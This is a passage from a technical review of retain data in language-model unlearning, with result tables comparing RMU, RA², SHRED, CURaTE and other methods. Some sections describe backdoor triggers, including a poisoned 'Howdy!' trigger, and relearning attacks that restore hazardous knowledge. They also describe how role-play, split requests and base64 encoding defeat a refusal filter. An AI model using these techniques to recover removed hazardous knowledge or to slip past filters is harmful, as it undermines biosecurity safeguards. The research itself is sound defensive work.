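Another explanation, which fits the coverage argument, is that the model seemed to use many of the same internal representations whatever the language. When Xiang and colleagues asked the English-taught model questions in German but told it to answer in English, its score rose by 61 points, so it had understood the questions and recalled the facts. Unlearning left the similarity between languages mostly intact in the early and middle layers and changed mainly the later ones. Forgetting also tended to transfer more between language pairs that gained more from this kind of prompting,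 with a correlation of 0.50. If an English retain question activates many of the same representations as its German translation, English retain data also covers part of the German capability.

### Features and topics

A list of topics can be a poor guide to what a retain set protects, as a small change to the worked example shows. Suppose the only retain input is (1, 1, 0), which uses the first two weights together. Gradient descent then changes only the third weight, so the outputs on (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) both stay at 1. This single retain example protects two capabilities, although neither appears in the retain set on its own.

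In this example, the retain loss would not prevent raising the first weight by 1 and lowering the second by 1, which would ruin both outputs without changing the output on the retain input. The capabilities survive because the forget loss pushes those two weights equally. A forget input such as (2, 1, 1) would push them unequally and damage both capabilities.

Protection depends on which internal features the retain text activates and how the forget loss changes the parameters. A retain set can include a topic without activating the features a capability depends on. For example, an encyclopaedia article about a programming language may contain no code. A retain set can also protect a topic it never mentions, as RMU's did with ScienceQA. Similarly, Chang and Lee found that questions with the same sentence form as the forget questions protected knowledge about people better than questions about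 similar people did.

This also helps explain why distance from the forgotten topic does not reliably protect a capability from degrading. With SUITE, performance on the more distant tiers of questions, which training left out, often fell at least as much as performance on the closer tiers it included.

Explaining the damage by shared features risks being circular, because we can always say after the fact that protected skills shared features with the retain set and damaged ones didn't. A proper test would measure the overlap before unlearning. For example, UUE already identifies the directions that retain text barely activates. A researcher could run code or legal questions through the original model, compute how much of each hidden state lies in those directions, and check whether the skills with the largest share degrade the most after unlearning. The studies of entanglement measured overlap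 in advance, but between forget text and other text, rather than how much of an omitted skill the retain text covers.

Broad coverage doesn't necessarily require many examples. UUE's retention scores stayed stable with moderately fewer Wikitext samples and fell only when the set became much smaller. In *RA²* (2026), cutting the retain set from 500 Wikitext examples to 25 barely changed MMLU scores.

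### Mathematics, code and long answers

Mathematical reasoning is a strong test of whether omitted capabilities degrade, because encyclopaedia text contains few worked solutions. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* trained two reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 to forget hazardous biology, with Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as the general retain set.

The paper compares three versions of the training. The first is ordinary RMU. The second pushes hidden states towards the random target on reasoning about the forget text as well as on the text itself. The third, R²MU, also adds a retain loss on solutions from LIMO, a collection of mathematics problems with worked reasoning. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. MATH-500 is a set of 500 mathematics problems.

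| Model and training | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, before unlearning | 93.8 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 73.4 |
| 14B, RMU | 72.9 | 33.3 | 40.5 | 68.2 |
| 14B, with reasoning in the forget set | 26.2 | 6.7 | 17.7 | 68.2 |
| 14B, R²MU | 91.0 | 50.0 | 48.0 | 68.4 |
| 8B, before unlearning | 86.0 | 33.3 | 38.9 | 53.0 |
| 8B, RMU | 86.4 | 26.0 | 36.0 | 46.0 |
| 8B, with reasoning in the forget set | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 45.6 |
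| 8B, R²MU | 84.2 | 33.3 | 40.4 | 46.4 |

On the larger model, RMU lowered the MATH-500 score by 21 points but the MMLU score by only 5, so a developer who checked only MMLU would have missed most of the damage. On the smaller model, RMU left the MATH-500 score unchanged, so a skill missing from the retain text doesn't always degrade.

The clearest evidence comes from comparing the second and third versions, which differ only in the retain loss on mathematics. The smaller model solved no problems on any of the three reasoning tests without this loss, and adding it brought the scores almost back to their original values while hardly changing MMLU. The damage was so much worse than with RMU alone because the extra forget loss acts directly on written reasoning.

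The added data contained mathematics, but it also restored performance on GPQA's science questions. The retain data apparently protected a general way of working through problems as well as knowledge of mathematics.

Once the retain data covered mathematics, giving it more weight preserved more of the skill. On the smaller model, raising the weight of the mathematics loss from 0.25 to 1 increased the MATH-500 score from 40.0% to 84.2%. This is consistent with the calculation, in which a larger weight reduces the damage along directions with nonzero curvature.

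*Towards Reasoning-Preserving Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) later found less reassuring results in models that handle images and text. Every method that changed parameters reduced reasoning ability in every part of the test, although reasoning wasn't the target. R²MU damaged reasoning severely, and the model often repeated words such as "wait". The paper's own method shifts the model's activations as it runs, without changing its parameters. Reasoning still dropped noticeably unless the method first removed the part of the shift that lay along directions used for reasoning. Null-space projection uses the same idea.

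When the material to be forgotten is itself mathematics, retain data that preserves related skills can also prevent the forgetting. *Mechanism-Guided Selective Unlearning for RLVR-Induced Reasoning* (2026) tried to make a 1.5-billion-parameter model forget three kinds of mathematics: counting and probability, geometry, and number theory. Gradient ascent reduced the number of correct answers in those categories from 45 to 22 out of 150. It also lowered scores by 10.5 percentage points on other kinds of mathematics and by 6.25 points on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Adding a next-token retain loss, at a strength that preserved the other skills, left 44 of the original 45 correct answers. As in the worked example with all three harmless inputs retained, protecting everything that the target skill used largely prevented its removal.

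There is less evidence on code. *Reveal and Release* (2025) made a model forget how to write code and used GSM8K as the retain set, because earlier work had found that coding and mathematics activate overlapping neurons. Researchers rarely choose retain data by shared features in this way. The model could still solve mathematics problems, but the test questions also came from GSM8K, so the result doesn't show what happened to skills that the retain set omitted.

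Unlearning could damage long answers more than multiple-choice scores suggest, because a longer answer gives the model more chances to go wrong. Suppose unlearning adds a 0.1% chance per token of an error the model never recovers from. A one-token MMLU answer would almost never be affected, but only about 37% of 1,000-token answers would avoid such an error. The larger loss on MATH-500 than on MMLU is consistent with this, though the two tests also differ in subject. Answers can also get shorter without an obvious loss of accuracy, as in the AIME results of Lu and colleagues. Separating the effects of length and subject would require short and long answers to the same questions.

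## Harmless questions that mention the forgotten subject

A retain set can cover a subject well and still leave out harmless questions that contain words from the forgotten subject. Those words appear in the forget set's hazardous text, but most of the retain set's harmless text doesn't contain them. Training therefore doesn't show the model how to respond to such questions, and the usual tests leave them out too.

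### One changed answer option

Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, exposed this gap by replacing one randomly chosen wrong answer in each MMLU question with "SARS-CoV-2", the forget-set term that Dang and colleagues later used in the same way. They left out 265 questions containing "NOT" or "EXCEPT", because the new option might have been a correct answer to those.

The original Zephyr-7B generally did better on the changed questions, presumably because an irrelevant option is easy to rule out. After RMU, accuracy fell by nearly 30% on college biology and by 28% across all subjects, to a level close to guessing. Another model was trained with RMU and latent adversarial training, which disturbs hidden states during training to make the forgetting harder to undo. It did worse than guessing in every category tested. Both unlearned models had scored close to the original on ordinary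 MMLU.

Later repeats on Zephyr-7B found a smaller drop. With the same change, Dang and colleagues measured 47.3% for RMU and 59.8% for the original model, and *RA²* reports 51.5% and 61.1%. Different RMU settings may explain why the results vary. In all three papers, though, the change helps the original model and hurts the unlearned one.

Thaker and colleagues also joined pairs of TOFU questions into single prompts, one question about an author to forget and one about an author to keep. In their example, a model retrained without the author to forget got the question about that author wrong and the other question right, which is the ideal result. A model unlearned with direct preference optimization refused the whole prompt, although this method did well on retain questions alone. Pairing the questions made little difference to gradient ascent, but its scores were already lower.

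### Unlearning as an accidental backdoor

Dang and colleagues call the missing property retain-robustness, which they define as an unlearning method's ability to preserve general knowledge and skills when a harmless query happens to contain words from the forget set. The definition excludes deliberate attacks.

They explain the failures by comparing unlearning to a backdoor attack, in which someone adds poisoned examples to a model's training data. The model then behaves normally until an input contains a trigger, such as a rare phrase, that makes it produce an output the attacker chose.

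| Backdoor attack | RMU |
|---|---|
| Poisoned training examples | The forget set |
| Trigger | Words from the forget set |
| Output the attacker chose | The random vector c·u |
| Clean training examples | The retain set |

The backdoor in RMU is unintended, but it is an easy way to lower the forget loss. Every forget token has the same target, c·u, so the model can learn to detect a feature that much of the forget text shares, such as the term "SARS-CoV-2", and produce c·u in response. Wikitext seldom contains the term, so this response barely raises the retain loss, as expected from the coverage argument.

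When the term later appears as an answer option in an anatomy question, the hidden states there move towards c·u. Attention, which passes information between tokens, carries this disturbance to later tokens, including the one where the model picks its answer, so a disturbance at one option can lead the model to answer incorrectly.

Several results fit this account. One RMU model responded with gibberish to harmless questions containing the word "Challenger". Dang and colleagues inserted two-token phrases from the forget set into MMLU questions and found that the phrases closest in meaning to their source documents reduced performance the most.

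Fine-tuning unlearned models on the cybersecurity forget set alone also restored their scores on hazardous biology. Text about cybersecurity doesn't teach virology, so the biology knowledge must still have been in the model, and unlearning had only blocked its use.

The analogy is imperfect, because the damage grows with the amount of forget text instead of appearing all at once. RMU's accuracy on MMLU was 52.7% with an inserted phrase of 2 tokens, 48.3% with 4, 44.6% with 8 and 41.8% with 16.

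### Adding noise to the retain targets

If the forget loss plants a backdoor, the retain loss is a natural place to defend against it. The remedy from Dang and colleagues, random noise augmentation, changes only the target of the retain loss. In RMU the loss becomes

L_retain = average of ‖h_θ(x) − (h_0(x) + δ)‖²

where δ is a random vector with mean zero and variance ν in each dimension. For methods that match outputs, they add δ to the frozen model's hidden state at layer 7, run the remaining layers, and use the resulting predictions as the target. Neither version needs an extra pass through the model.

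It isn't obvious why this should help RMU. Averaged over the noise, the loss for one token is

‖h_θ(x) − h_0(x)‖² + d·ν

where d is the number of dimensions. The second term doesn't depend on the model's parameters, so the noise leaves the average gradient unchanged and only makes individual training steps more erratic. Erratic steps can still lead training towards a model that small disturbances affect less, and the paper suggests that the noise has this smoothing effect. With output-based losses, the later layers transform the noise, so it can change the average target as well.

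The paper also gives a proof that noise improves robustness, but the proof assumes that the finished model's hidden states contain fresh random noise. The procedure adds noise only to the training targets, so the experiments are better evidence for this claim than the theorem is.

The table gives results on Zephyr-7B, with each score before and after adding noise. KL and squared error refer to the retain loss.

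| Method | MMLU with the answer swap | Ordinary MMLU | WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 59.8 | 58.4 | 54.4 |
| RMU | 47.3 → 52.3 | 56.8 → 56.9 | 28.2 → 29.8 |
| Adaptive RMU | 43.3 → 56.6 | 56.7 → 56.4 | 28.6 → 30.0 |
| Negative preference optimization + KL | 29.4 → 48.0 | 55.8 → 55.5 | 27.2 → 27.7 |
| Negative preference optimization + squared error | 43.2 → 46.3 | 56.2 → 56.7 | 26.2 → 28.8 |
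| Direct preference optimization + squared error | 24.9 → 56.0 | 53.5 → 53.0 | 25.9 → 29.2 |

Noise raised the answer-swap score for all nine methods in the paper, by 3 to 31 points. Ordinary MMLU scores hardly changed, and forgetting became slightly weaker. These are the best results from a search over noise levels, so they may be a little optimistic. More familiar ways to prevent overfitting were less reliable. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, raised RMU's answer-swap score to 49.7% but lowered Adaptive RMU's to 39.2%.

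RMU's gain disappeared when the inserted phrase was longer than one term. With noise, it scored 52.1% on two-token phrases and 41.4% on 16-token phrases, slightly less than without noise. Direct preference optimization with squared error kept most of its gain, and its score on the longest phrases rose from 32.6% to 52.2%.

Noise also made the forgetting easier to undo. When Dang and colleagues fine-tuned the models on forget text, those trained with noise recovered the hazardous knowledge faster than those trained without it. They generally recovered more of it even after fine-tuning on Wikitext.

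### A hazardous question before a harmless one

A single out-of-place term is a mild test. *RA²*, from October 2026, uses it alongside two others, and in all three the question being scored has a harmless answer:

- **MMLU Perturbed** is the answer-swap test.
- **WMDP→MMLU** puts a hazardous WMDP question, with its answer, before an ordinary MMLU question. Only the answer to the MMLU question counts.
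- **Bio-MNCP** puts a short label before an MMLU question, either "general biology" or "biosecurity risk". The question itself can be about something unrelated, such as accounting for inventory.

The table compares three methods on Zephyr-7B. WMDP is the average for biology and cybersecurity.

| Model | WMDP | Ordinary MMLU | Answer swap | Hazardous question first | "Biosecurity risk" label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
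| Before unlearning | 53.9 | 58.1 | 61.1 | 55.9 | 53.1 |
| RMU | 27.0 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 29.4 | 50.0 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 30.6 | 57.5 | 46.5 | 24.6 | 42.2 |
| RA² | 28.3 | 56.6 | 55.7 | 43.0 | 56.2 |

RMU and RA² score almost the same on ordinary MMLU. When a hazardous question comes before the MMLU question, RMU falls to 29.4%, not far above guessing, while RA² scores 43.0%. Both are well below the original model's 55.9%. Over ten training runs with different random seeds, RMU averaged 29.5% and RA² averaged 42.2%.

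The label test is weaker evidence. Its single-run scores are all multiples of 1/64, which suggests that it has only 64 questions. RA²'s apparent improvement over the original model would then be a difference of only two questions.

One example from the paper asks what pigment gives plants their green colour. The RMU model answered chlorophyll when the question appeared alone. With a preface stating that the prompt appears in a biosecurity risk review and that no operational instructions are needed, RMU's output became "This is a saaaa", while the RA² model still answered chlorophyll. Such prefaces also affected RA². When asked which blood cells carry oxygen, it correctly named red blood cells but garbled the words "contain" and "protein".

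### Nearby retain states as the destination

RMU sends hidden states on forget text to a random point. The model's later layers have probably never processed anything like it, so their output can be nonsense. RA², short for Retain-Anchored Attraction, draws those states towards hidden states from retain text instead. The retain data therefore supplies a destination for the forget loss as well as the examples for the retain loss. On Zephyr-7B, the method works as follows:

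1. Run Wikitext through the model and collect about 5,300 hidden states at layer 7. Choose 5,000 of them as anchors, favouring states that are far apart.
2. Refresh the anchors for 100 steps without training the model. Each refresh moves an anchor a tenth of the way towards the average of the retain states assigned to it, then rescales it to length 1.
3. For each token of forget text, find the three anchors whose directions are closest to that of its hidden state. Weight each anchor in proportion to exp(−(1 − s)), where s is its cosine similarity to the hidden state.
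4. Compute the forget loss as the weighted average of 1 − s over the three anchors.
5. Compute the retain loss as the squared distance between the current and frozen hidden states on retain text, at layer 8.
6. Multiply the forget loss by 0.01 and the retain loss by 260, add them, and update some of the weights in layers 5 to 8.
7. Repeat for 250 training steps, refreshing the anchors from each new retain batch.

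If the three similarities are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, the anchor weights are about 0.38, 0.34 and 0.28, so the hidden state moves towards a blend of all three anchors rather than towards the nearest one alone.

This can cause forgetting only if the anchors lack the hazardous content. When a state that encodes a detail about a virus moves towards states from encyclopaedia articles, it loses some of that detail but stays in a region that the later layers can process. Anchors from virology papers might preserve the knowledge that the model is supposed to lose. The WMDP experiments take their anchors from Wikitext, so they don't test that possibility.

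The best evidence that it matters where the hidden states are sent comes from reversing the sign of the forget loss, which pushes them away from the anchors. This barely changed forgetting (27.9%) or ordinary MMLU accuracy (57.1%), but it cut accuracy after a hazardous question from 43.0% to 24.0%.

The method needs careful tuning, as a separate set of runs with different forget weights shows.

| Forget weight | WMDP | Ordinary MMLU | Hazardous question first |
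|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0067 | 49.7 | 57.9 | 53.9 |
| 0.0100 | 30.6 | 56.8 | 44.6 |
| 0.0133 | 28.1 | 56.1 | 32.6 |

The lowest weight removes hardly any hazardous knowledge. The highest removes slightly more than the middle one but lowers the score on harmless questions that follow hazardous ones by 12 points. Reducing the retain weight from 260 to 80 similarly lowers that score from 43.0% to 29.3%, while ordinary MMLU falls by only 1.3 points. A developer who tuned either weight on ordinary MMLU would probably miss these drops.

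RA²'s advantage over RMU is also less clear on Qwen3-8B. After a hazardous question, RA² scored 50.6% and RMU 44.5%, but RA² was already ahead on ordinary MMLU, by 66.6% to 57.3%. Adding the hazardous question lowered RA²'s score by 16.0 points and RMU's by 12.8. RA² did better on this model because it preserved more general knowledge, even though the hazardous context affected it at least as much.

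A method can also score well without a special destination. In another comparison on Zephyr, negative preference optimization scored 45.3% after a hazardous question, higher than RA² alone, but its ordinary MMLU score was lower, at 54.2%. Combining the two methods raised those scores to 49.1% and 57.3%.

### Mixed examples, noise or a new destination

The most direct remedy would be for the retain set to include harmless questions that contain words from the forget set. If those words made the model's answers worse, the retain loss would then rise. Thaker and colleagues, Dang and colleagues and *RA²* use such questions for testing, so their results don't show what training on them would do.

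Training on questions that share a word with the forget set brought no clear benefit in SUITE. With circuit breakers, training on harmless requests that sound harmful reduced over-refusal, but including too many let more attacks through.

Mixed examples can create the same conflict as refusals in a circuit breaker retain set when the hazardous text comes first. If the retain loss covered the whole prompt, it would hold the hidden states on the hazardous question in place while the forget loss pushed them away. Computing the retain loss only on the harmless question avoids this direct conflict. Training could then make the answer depend less on the disrupted states before it.

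Noise is easier to apply because it needs no new examples and works with several forget losses. On the answer-swap test, it can do as well as RA². Adaptive RMU with noise finished 3.2 points below the original model, while RA² finished 5.4 points below. Those figures come from different papers with slightly different baselines, and the main comparisons in *RA²* don't include models trained with noise. RMU's weak results on longer phrases are a reason to doubt that noise alone would be enough for an entire hazardous question.

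There is direct evidence for RA² on that harder test, but the method adds anchors and several settings to tune. Training on Zephyr took three times as long as RMU but still only about five minutes, so compute is a minor concern. A developer could also combine the remedies, since mixed examples and noise change the retain loss while RA² changes the forget loss. For harmless questions that mention a forgotten subject, I would try mixed examples first, because they specify the desired behaviour directly.

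### Is some sensitivity desirable?

One objection is that a model should be more cautious near a forgotten subject, since someone who has just asked about a dangerous virus may also be looking for dangerous help with the next question. Thaker and colleagues also point out that if a retain question depends on forgotten information, successful unlearning should make the model worse at answering it.

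*RA²* addresses this by defining harmlessness by the answer rather than the words around the question. An answer is benign if it neither conveys the knowledge to be removed nor helps someone infer or retrieve it. By that standard, naming chlorophyll is benign, and a model is no safer for failing to do it. Gibberish is also a poor substitute for a refusal because it doesn't tell the user that the model is declining to help. A developer who wants refusals in suspicious conversations can train for them separately.

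This reply would be less convincing if tolerating forget-related words also brought back the hazardous knowledge. The paper tests a related risk by reversing the order and putting an ordinary MMLU question before a WMDP question. RA² scored 29.6% on biology and 25.3% on cybersecurity, compared with 29.3% and 27.3% on the WMDP questions alone. Putting a harmless question first therefore didn't restore the knowledge, although an attacker could try much more.

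The objection is stronger when the harmless answer is close to the forgotten material. An answer about how viruses enter cells could help a biology student, but it could also be one step in a series of questions with a dangerous purpose. Whether it "helps someone infer" hazardous knowledge is a judgement about the subject, which the developer has to make before deciding which mixed questions the model should still answer.

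## Selecting retain data automatically, or doing without it

Most of the remedies so far require a developer to find or write suitable retain examples. Some recent methods select them automatically from a large corpus, and others use no retain set at all. The effort either approach saves depends on how much retain data a method needs.

### How many examples are enough

*RA²* tests its own unlearning method with Wikitext sets of different sizes, up to 500 examples. Each smaller set is a subset of the larger ones. Every run presented the same total number of examples, counting repeats, so the run with 25 examples showed each one twenty times as often as the run with 500.

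| Retain examples | MMLU | MMLU with the answer swap | MMLU after a hazardous question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 56.6 | 56.7 | 41.8 |
| 250 | 52.9 | 53.2 | 44.2 |
| 100 | 55.9 | 58.3 | 52.0 |
| 50 | 54.9 | 57.4 | 50.1 |
| 25 | 56.0 | 58.1 | 51.8 |

MMLU scores don't fall steadily as the retain set shrinks. Training with 250 retain examples gave a score 3 points lower than training with a 100-example subset of them, so differences of that size are probably chance. The retain loss is still essential, because setting its weight to zero lowered MMLU to 26.8, close to random guessing.

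A few passages may be enough, because even 25 passages of 512 tokens each would supply about three times as many hidden states as each state has dimensions.

The last column is hard to interpret because the table has no forgetting scores. Accuracy after a hazardous question rose by about 10 points with the smaller sets, but it rose by a similar amount when the forget weight was too low to remove much hazardous knowledge. The smaller sets may therefore just have weakened forgetting.

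The experiment also varies the amount of retain text much more than the kind. Every subset is encyclopaedia prose, and MMLU doesn't cover code or long mathematical solutions. Adding more text of the same kind seems to improve MMLU scores little, but 25 examples of a different kind might protect other skills better or worse.

If a small retain set is enough, most of the effort goes into deciding what to put in it. In *CURaTE*, Bae, Lee and Yang (2026) list retain sets of 150 to 3,800 examples for four benchmarks. They measured training times of 196 seconds per round of forget requests for gradient ascent and 230 for gradient difference, which also uses retain data and took about 17% longer. Those times exclude collecting the data, which they argue can be very slow and delays the response to a request.

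TOFU comes with a retain set, but Maini and colleagues predicted in 2024 that finding a suitable one would be a challenge in real use. Developers often can't obtain the complete retain set, so *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* approximates it by combining text related to the forget set with general text.

### Searching a corpus by gradient

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Antipodal Search Done Right for Data Pareto Improvement of LLM Unlearning*, consider a developer who has seen an unwanted output and has the training corpus but no labelled forget or retain set. They define a "data Pareto improvement" as a choice of data that strengthens forgetting without a disproportionate loss of retention, or improves retention without weakening forgetting. The unlearning algorithm stays the same.

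Their search method, RASLIK, works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the next-token loss on the unwanted output, q.
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss on each example in the corpus.
3. Compress every gradient by taking its dot products with the same random vectors of +1s and −1s, then rescale the result to length 1.
4. Score each example by the dot product of its compressed gradient with that of q. This approximates the cosine of the angle between g and q.
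5. Put the examples with the highest scores in the forget set and those with the most negative scores in the retain set.

Liu and colleagues tested this on two models, with 2.8 and 7 billion parameters. In one task, they mixed 5,000 poisoned examples into 52,000 ordinary instructions, so that the word "Howdy!" made the model write science fiction. They compared RASLIK with random selection, keyword search, a text-embedding model, and an oracle given the list of poisoned examples. In their example outputs, the model still wrote science fiction after unlearning with randomly selected data, but not after unlearning with data selected by RASLIK.

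RASLIK also achieved better trade-offs than the oracle. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the random compression, which makes borderline selections less sensitive to small changes in the gradients. The oracle's advantage was also limited because it had information about which examples were unwanted, but not about which harmless ones would help most.

RASLIK's retain set is an odd choice for protecting knowledge, because it consists of the examples that forgetting is least likely to damage. Their gradients point against q, so a forget step already lowers the loss on them. Training on them pushes the weights in much the same direction as the forget loss, which may speed up forgetting but does little to protect harmless text whose gradient resembles q.

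### GRACE

Bushipaka, D'Angelo and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, object that RASLIK scores examples one at a time. The selected examples can be nearly identical, and an example isn't necessarily useful for retention just because it is unlike the target. GRACE chooses examples that work well as a group:

1. Average the compressed gradients of 10 or 20 examples of the unwanted behaviour. This gives the forget direction, g_f.
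2. Find the corpus examples whose gradients are most similar to g_f, taking four times as many as the forget set needs.
3. From this pool, choose a forget set whose gradients add up to a close approximation of g_f, using only positive weights.
4. Remove the pool from the corpus. For each remaining example, subtract the part of its gradient that lies along g_f, using the same projection formula as GRU.
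5. Group these projected gradients into 10 or 20 clusters.
6. From each cluster, choose 10 examples whose projected gradients together approximate the cluster's average.

Steps 3 and 6 use orthogonal matching pursuit. It picks the example that best matches the target vector, works out how much of the target the chosen examples can reproduce, and then looks for the best match to the remainder. A near-duplicate of a chosen example matches little of the remainder, so the algorithm tends to skip it.

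Bushipaka and colleagues hid 100 Harry Potter examples among 15,000 general instructions, and 200 WMDP biology questions among 20,000 medical ones. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on each mixture, then unlearned with four forget losses. GRACE found 82% of the hidden biology examples with Llama, compared with 62% for RASLIK and 56% for an embedding search. It found only 47% of the Harry Potter examples, slightly fewer than the embedding search.

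The table gives retention on unused examples from the same mixtures, averaged over the two tasks. Each cell lists the scores for embedding search, RASLIK and GRACE in that order. The embedding search selects the texts least similar to the target as retain data.

| Forget loss | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Gradient difference | 0.21 / 0.30 / 0.46 | 0.18 / 0.11 / 0.24 |
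| SimNPO | 0.50 / 0.46 / 0.53 | 0.47 / 0.39 / 0.45 |
| Negative preference optimization | 0.49 / 0.37 / 0.46 | 0.45 / 0.33 / 0.45 |
| RMU | 0.26 / 0.26 / 0.27 | 0.27 / 0.28 / 0.31 |

GRACE beat RASLIK in all eight comparisons and the embedding search in six, with almost no difference in forgetting. On MMLU, GRACE beat RASLIK in 15 of 16 runs, but the embedding search beat GRACE in 10 of 16. GRACE's advantage over the embedding search therefore seems to be mostly on text similar to the training mixture. GRACE also requires computing a gradient for every example in the corpus, and selection took 25 to 37 minutes.

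The ablations cast doubt on whether projection protects knowledge. Without projection, retention on Llama with SimNPO was 0.01 higher on both tasks, but forgetting was weaker. Removing the clusters changed neither score with SimNPO and lowered retention by at most 0.02 with RMU. GRACE may do better mainly because it selects typical examples, while RASLIK and the embedding search select extreme ones. A random sample would also contain typical examples, so the lack of a random baseline is a serious gap.

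Step 4 also leaves some harmless text unprotected. For the biology task, the pool contains 800 examples and the forget set 200, so about 600 examples are in neither the forget set nor the retain set. Their gradients are among the most similar to the forget direction, so the harmless ones are those that forgetting is most likely to damage.

The choice of forget set also affects retention. In the biology task with SimNPO on Llama, retention was 0.48 when RASLIK selected both sets, 0.51 when GRACE selected only the forget set, 0.55 when GRACE selected only the retain set, and 0.57 when GRACE selected both. *Confess What You Know* (2026) offers a possible reason. When a forget set includes examples that the model never memorised, unlearning them removes nothing, but their gradients cause most of the damage on the retain set. A more accurate search puts fewer unmemorised examples in the forget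 set.

### Keeping the predictable tokens

SHRED, the method that Hu and colleagues propose, needs no retain set because it finds material to preserve inside the forget documents. In a sentence giving an author's date of birth, the words "was born on" are easy to predict, while the date is specific to that author. Hu and colleagues found that such specific tokens usually have a lower probability than the words around them, even when the model has memorised the document. SHRED uses this difference:

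1. Run each forget document through the original model and record the probability of each token that actually comes next. Skip the opening tokens, which are hard to predict only because they have little context.
2. Mark the less probable half of the remaining tokens for forgetting.
3. For every other token, use the original model's prediction as the training target.
4. For a marked token, set its probability to zero and scale up the rest to form the target.
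5. Train the model to match all these targets with a KL loss over the most likely tokens.

For example, suppose the original model gives "June" a probability of 0.6, "March" 0.2, "August" 0.1 and all other tokens combined 0.1. If "June" is the memorised month, the new target is 0 for "June", 0.5 for "March", 0.25 for "August" and 0.25 for the rest. Unlike gradient ascent, this target gives training a fixed endpoint. A second version of SHRED also removes the most likely alternatives, to make the model forget paraphrases too.

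The unmarked tokens take the place of a retain set. Hu and colleagues got worse trade-offs when they marked every token than when they marked 50% or 75% of them, so the unmarked tokens help.

SHRED made models forget well on several benchmarks. On MUSE News, it reduced the overlap between the model's continuations and the original articles from 0.584 to 0.202, close to the 0.208 of a model retrained without those articles. For real people on RWKU, it lowered the forgetting score from 80.1 to 27.7 and general ability from 63.5 to 56.5. A cross-entropy method with a retain set did better on both, at 26.5 and 58.2, so these results don't quite support Hu and colleagues' claim that SHRED has the best trade-off on all four of their benchmarks.

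The predictable tokens in a forget document cover grammar and common phrases but few facts about other people or events. By the coverage argument, SHRED should preserve general language ability better than it preserves knowledge close to the forget set.

SHRED also can't remove facts that aren't in its forget documents. This makes it a poor fit for WMDP, where the aim is to remove a whole field. On WMDP cybersecurity, SHRED lowered accuracy by only about 3 to 5 points unless the learning rate was high enough to ruin the model's MMLU score. Hu and colleagues found that for 46.1% of the questions, the forget corpus contained a keyword from the correct answer. They inspected five of these matches, and only one involved knowledge that would help answer the question. They treat WMDP as outside SHRED's scope.

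### Filtering prompts without changing the model

CURaTE puts a filter in front of the language model and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The filter refuses prompts that match a stored forget request. Bae and colleagues call this behavioural unlearning, since the knowledge remains in the model.

Before deployment, they trained a small embedding model to recognise when two questions ask for the same thing. They took 6,000 questions from a public dataset and had a language model write a paraphrase of each, along with similar-looking questions that have different answers. Training pulls paraphrases together and pushes the lookalikes apart. The finished system then works in three steps:

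1. When a forget request arrives, compute its embedding and store it.
2. When a user sends a prompt, compute its embedding and find the most similar stored request.
3. If their cosine similarity is at least 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the benchmark, return a refusal. Otherwise, pass the prompt to the unchanged model.

Adding each round of new requests took 0.04 seconds, compared with about three to five minutes for the methods that trained the model's weights or an adapter. The filter added 0.01 seconds to each prompt. With a million stored requests, an approximate search took 0.115 seconds.

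The lookalike questions serve as a retain set by marking where refusal should stop. Averaged over four benchmarks, 90% of the prompts the filter blocked were ones it should have blocked. When Bae and colleagues replaced the lookalikes with unrelated questions, this fell to 58%. The method still needs retain data, but the developer has to create it only once and doesn't need to match it to any particular forget request.

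The filter doesn't help if someone can run the model without it, as they can when the weights are released. It can also miss disguised prompts. At a threshold of 0.8, it caught 78% of attacks that used role-play but only 41% of those that split the request into pieces. Encoding prompts in base64, which turns them into unreadable characters, largely defeated the filter.

*On Large Language Model Continual Unlearning* (2024) describes an earlier method, O3, that also uses no retain data. O3 trains an adapter to forget and uses a detector to set the adapter's strength for each prompt. A penalty that keeps the adapter's updates orthogonal partly substitutes for retain data. In a test on classifying user requests by intent, raising the penalty's weight from 0 to 0.1 increased retained accuracy from 21.8% to 97.0%.

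O3 did much worse when Bae and colleagues reran it. On TOFU, its score on other fictitious authors fell from 0.973 to 0.093 after three rounds. On school science questions, it preserved other knowledge well but often failed to forget when the researchers reworded the questions. Such a method depends heavily on its detector, since applying the adapter to the wrong prompts damages harmless answers.

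### Are retain sets dispensable?

SHRED and CURaTE look best on tests far from the forget set. The table gives each method's scores before and after unlearning on some near and distant tests.

| Method and task | Near the forget set | Far from it |
|---|---|---|
| SHRED, TOFU | Other fictitious authors: 0.99 → 0.74 | World facts: 0.02 → 0.11 |
| SHRED, MUSE News | Other news: 0.552 → 0.389 | Not reported |
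| SHRED, facts about entities | Not reported | MMLU: 0.501 → 0.512 |
| CURaTE, TOFU | Lookalike questions: 0.599 → 0.597 | World facts: 0.913 → 0.913 |
| CURaTE, TruthfulQA | Lookalike questions: 0.701 → 0.593 | Common sense: 0.826 → 0.815 |

SHRED cut scores by about a quarter on the other fictitious authors and by nearly 30% on other news. The composite score for TOFU still rose from 0.63 to 0.66, because the model became better at questions about the real world. Fine-tuning on the fictitious authors had suppressed its real-world knowledge, and unlearning some of those authors partly restored it.

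In *Hierarchical Federated Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025), accuracy on the retained authors similarly fell from 89.9% to 66.1% between the first and fifth epochs of unlearning on TOFU, while accuracy on world facts fell only from 81.9% to 79.9%.

Retain data seems to help preserve nearby knowledge, though not always. On the other fictitious authors, gradient difference scored 0.89 and SHRED 0.74, but gradient difference had an advantage because its retain examples came from the same group of authors. On MUSE Books, SHRED kept slightly more of the related knowledge (0.519) than the best method with a retain set (0.512), and all the methods scored well below the original model's 0.669.

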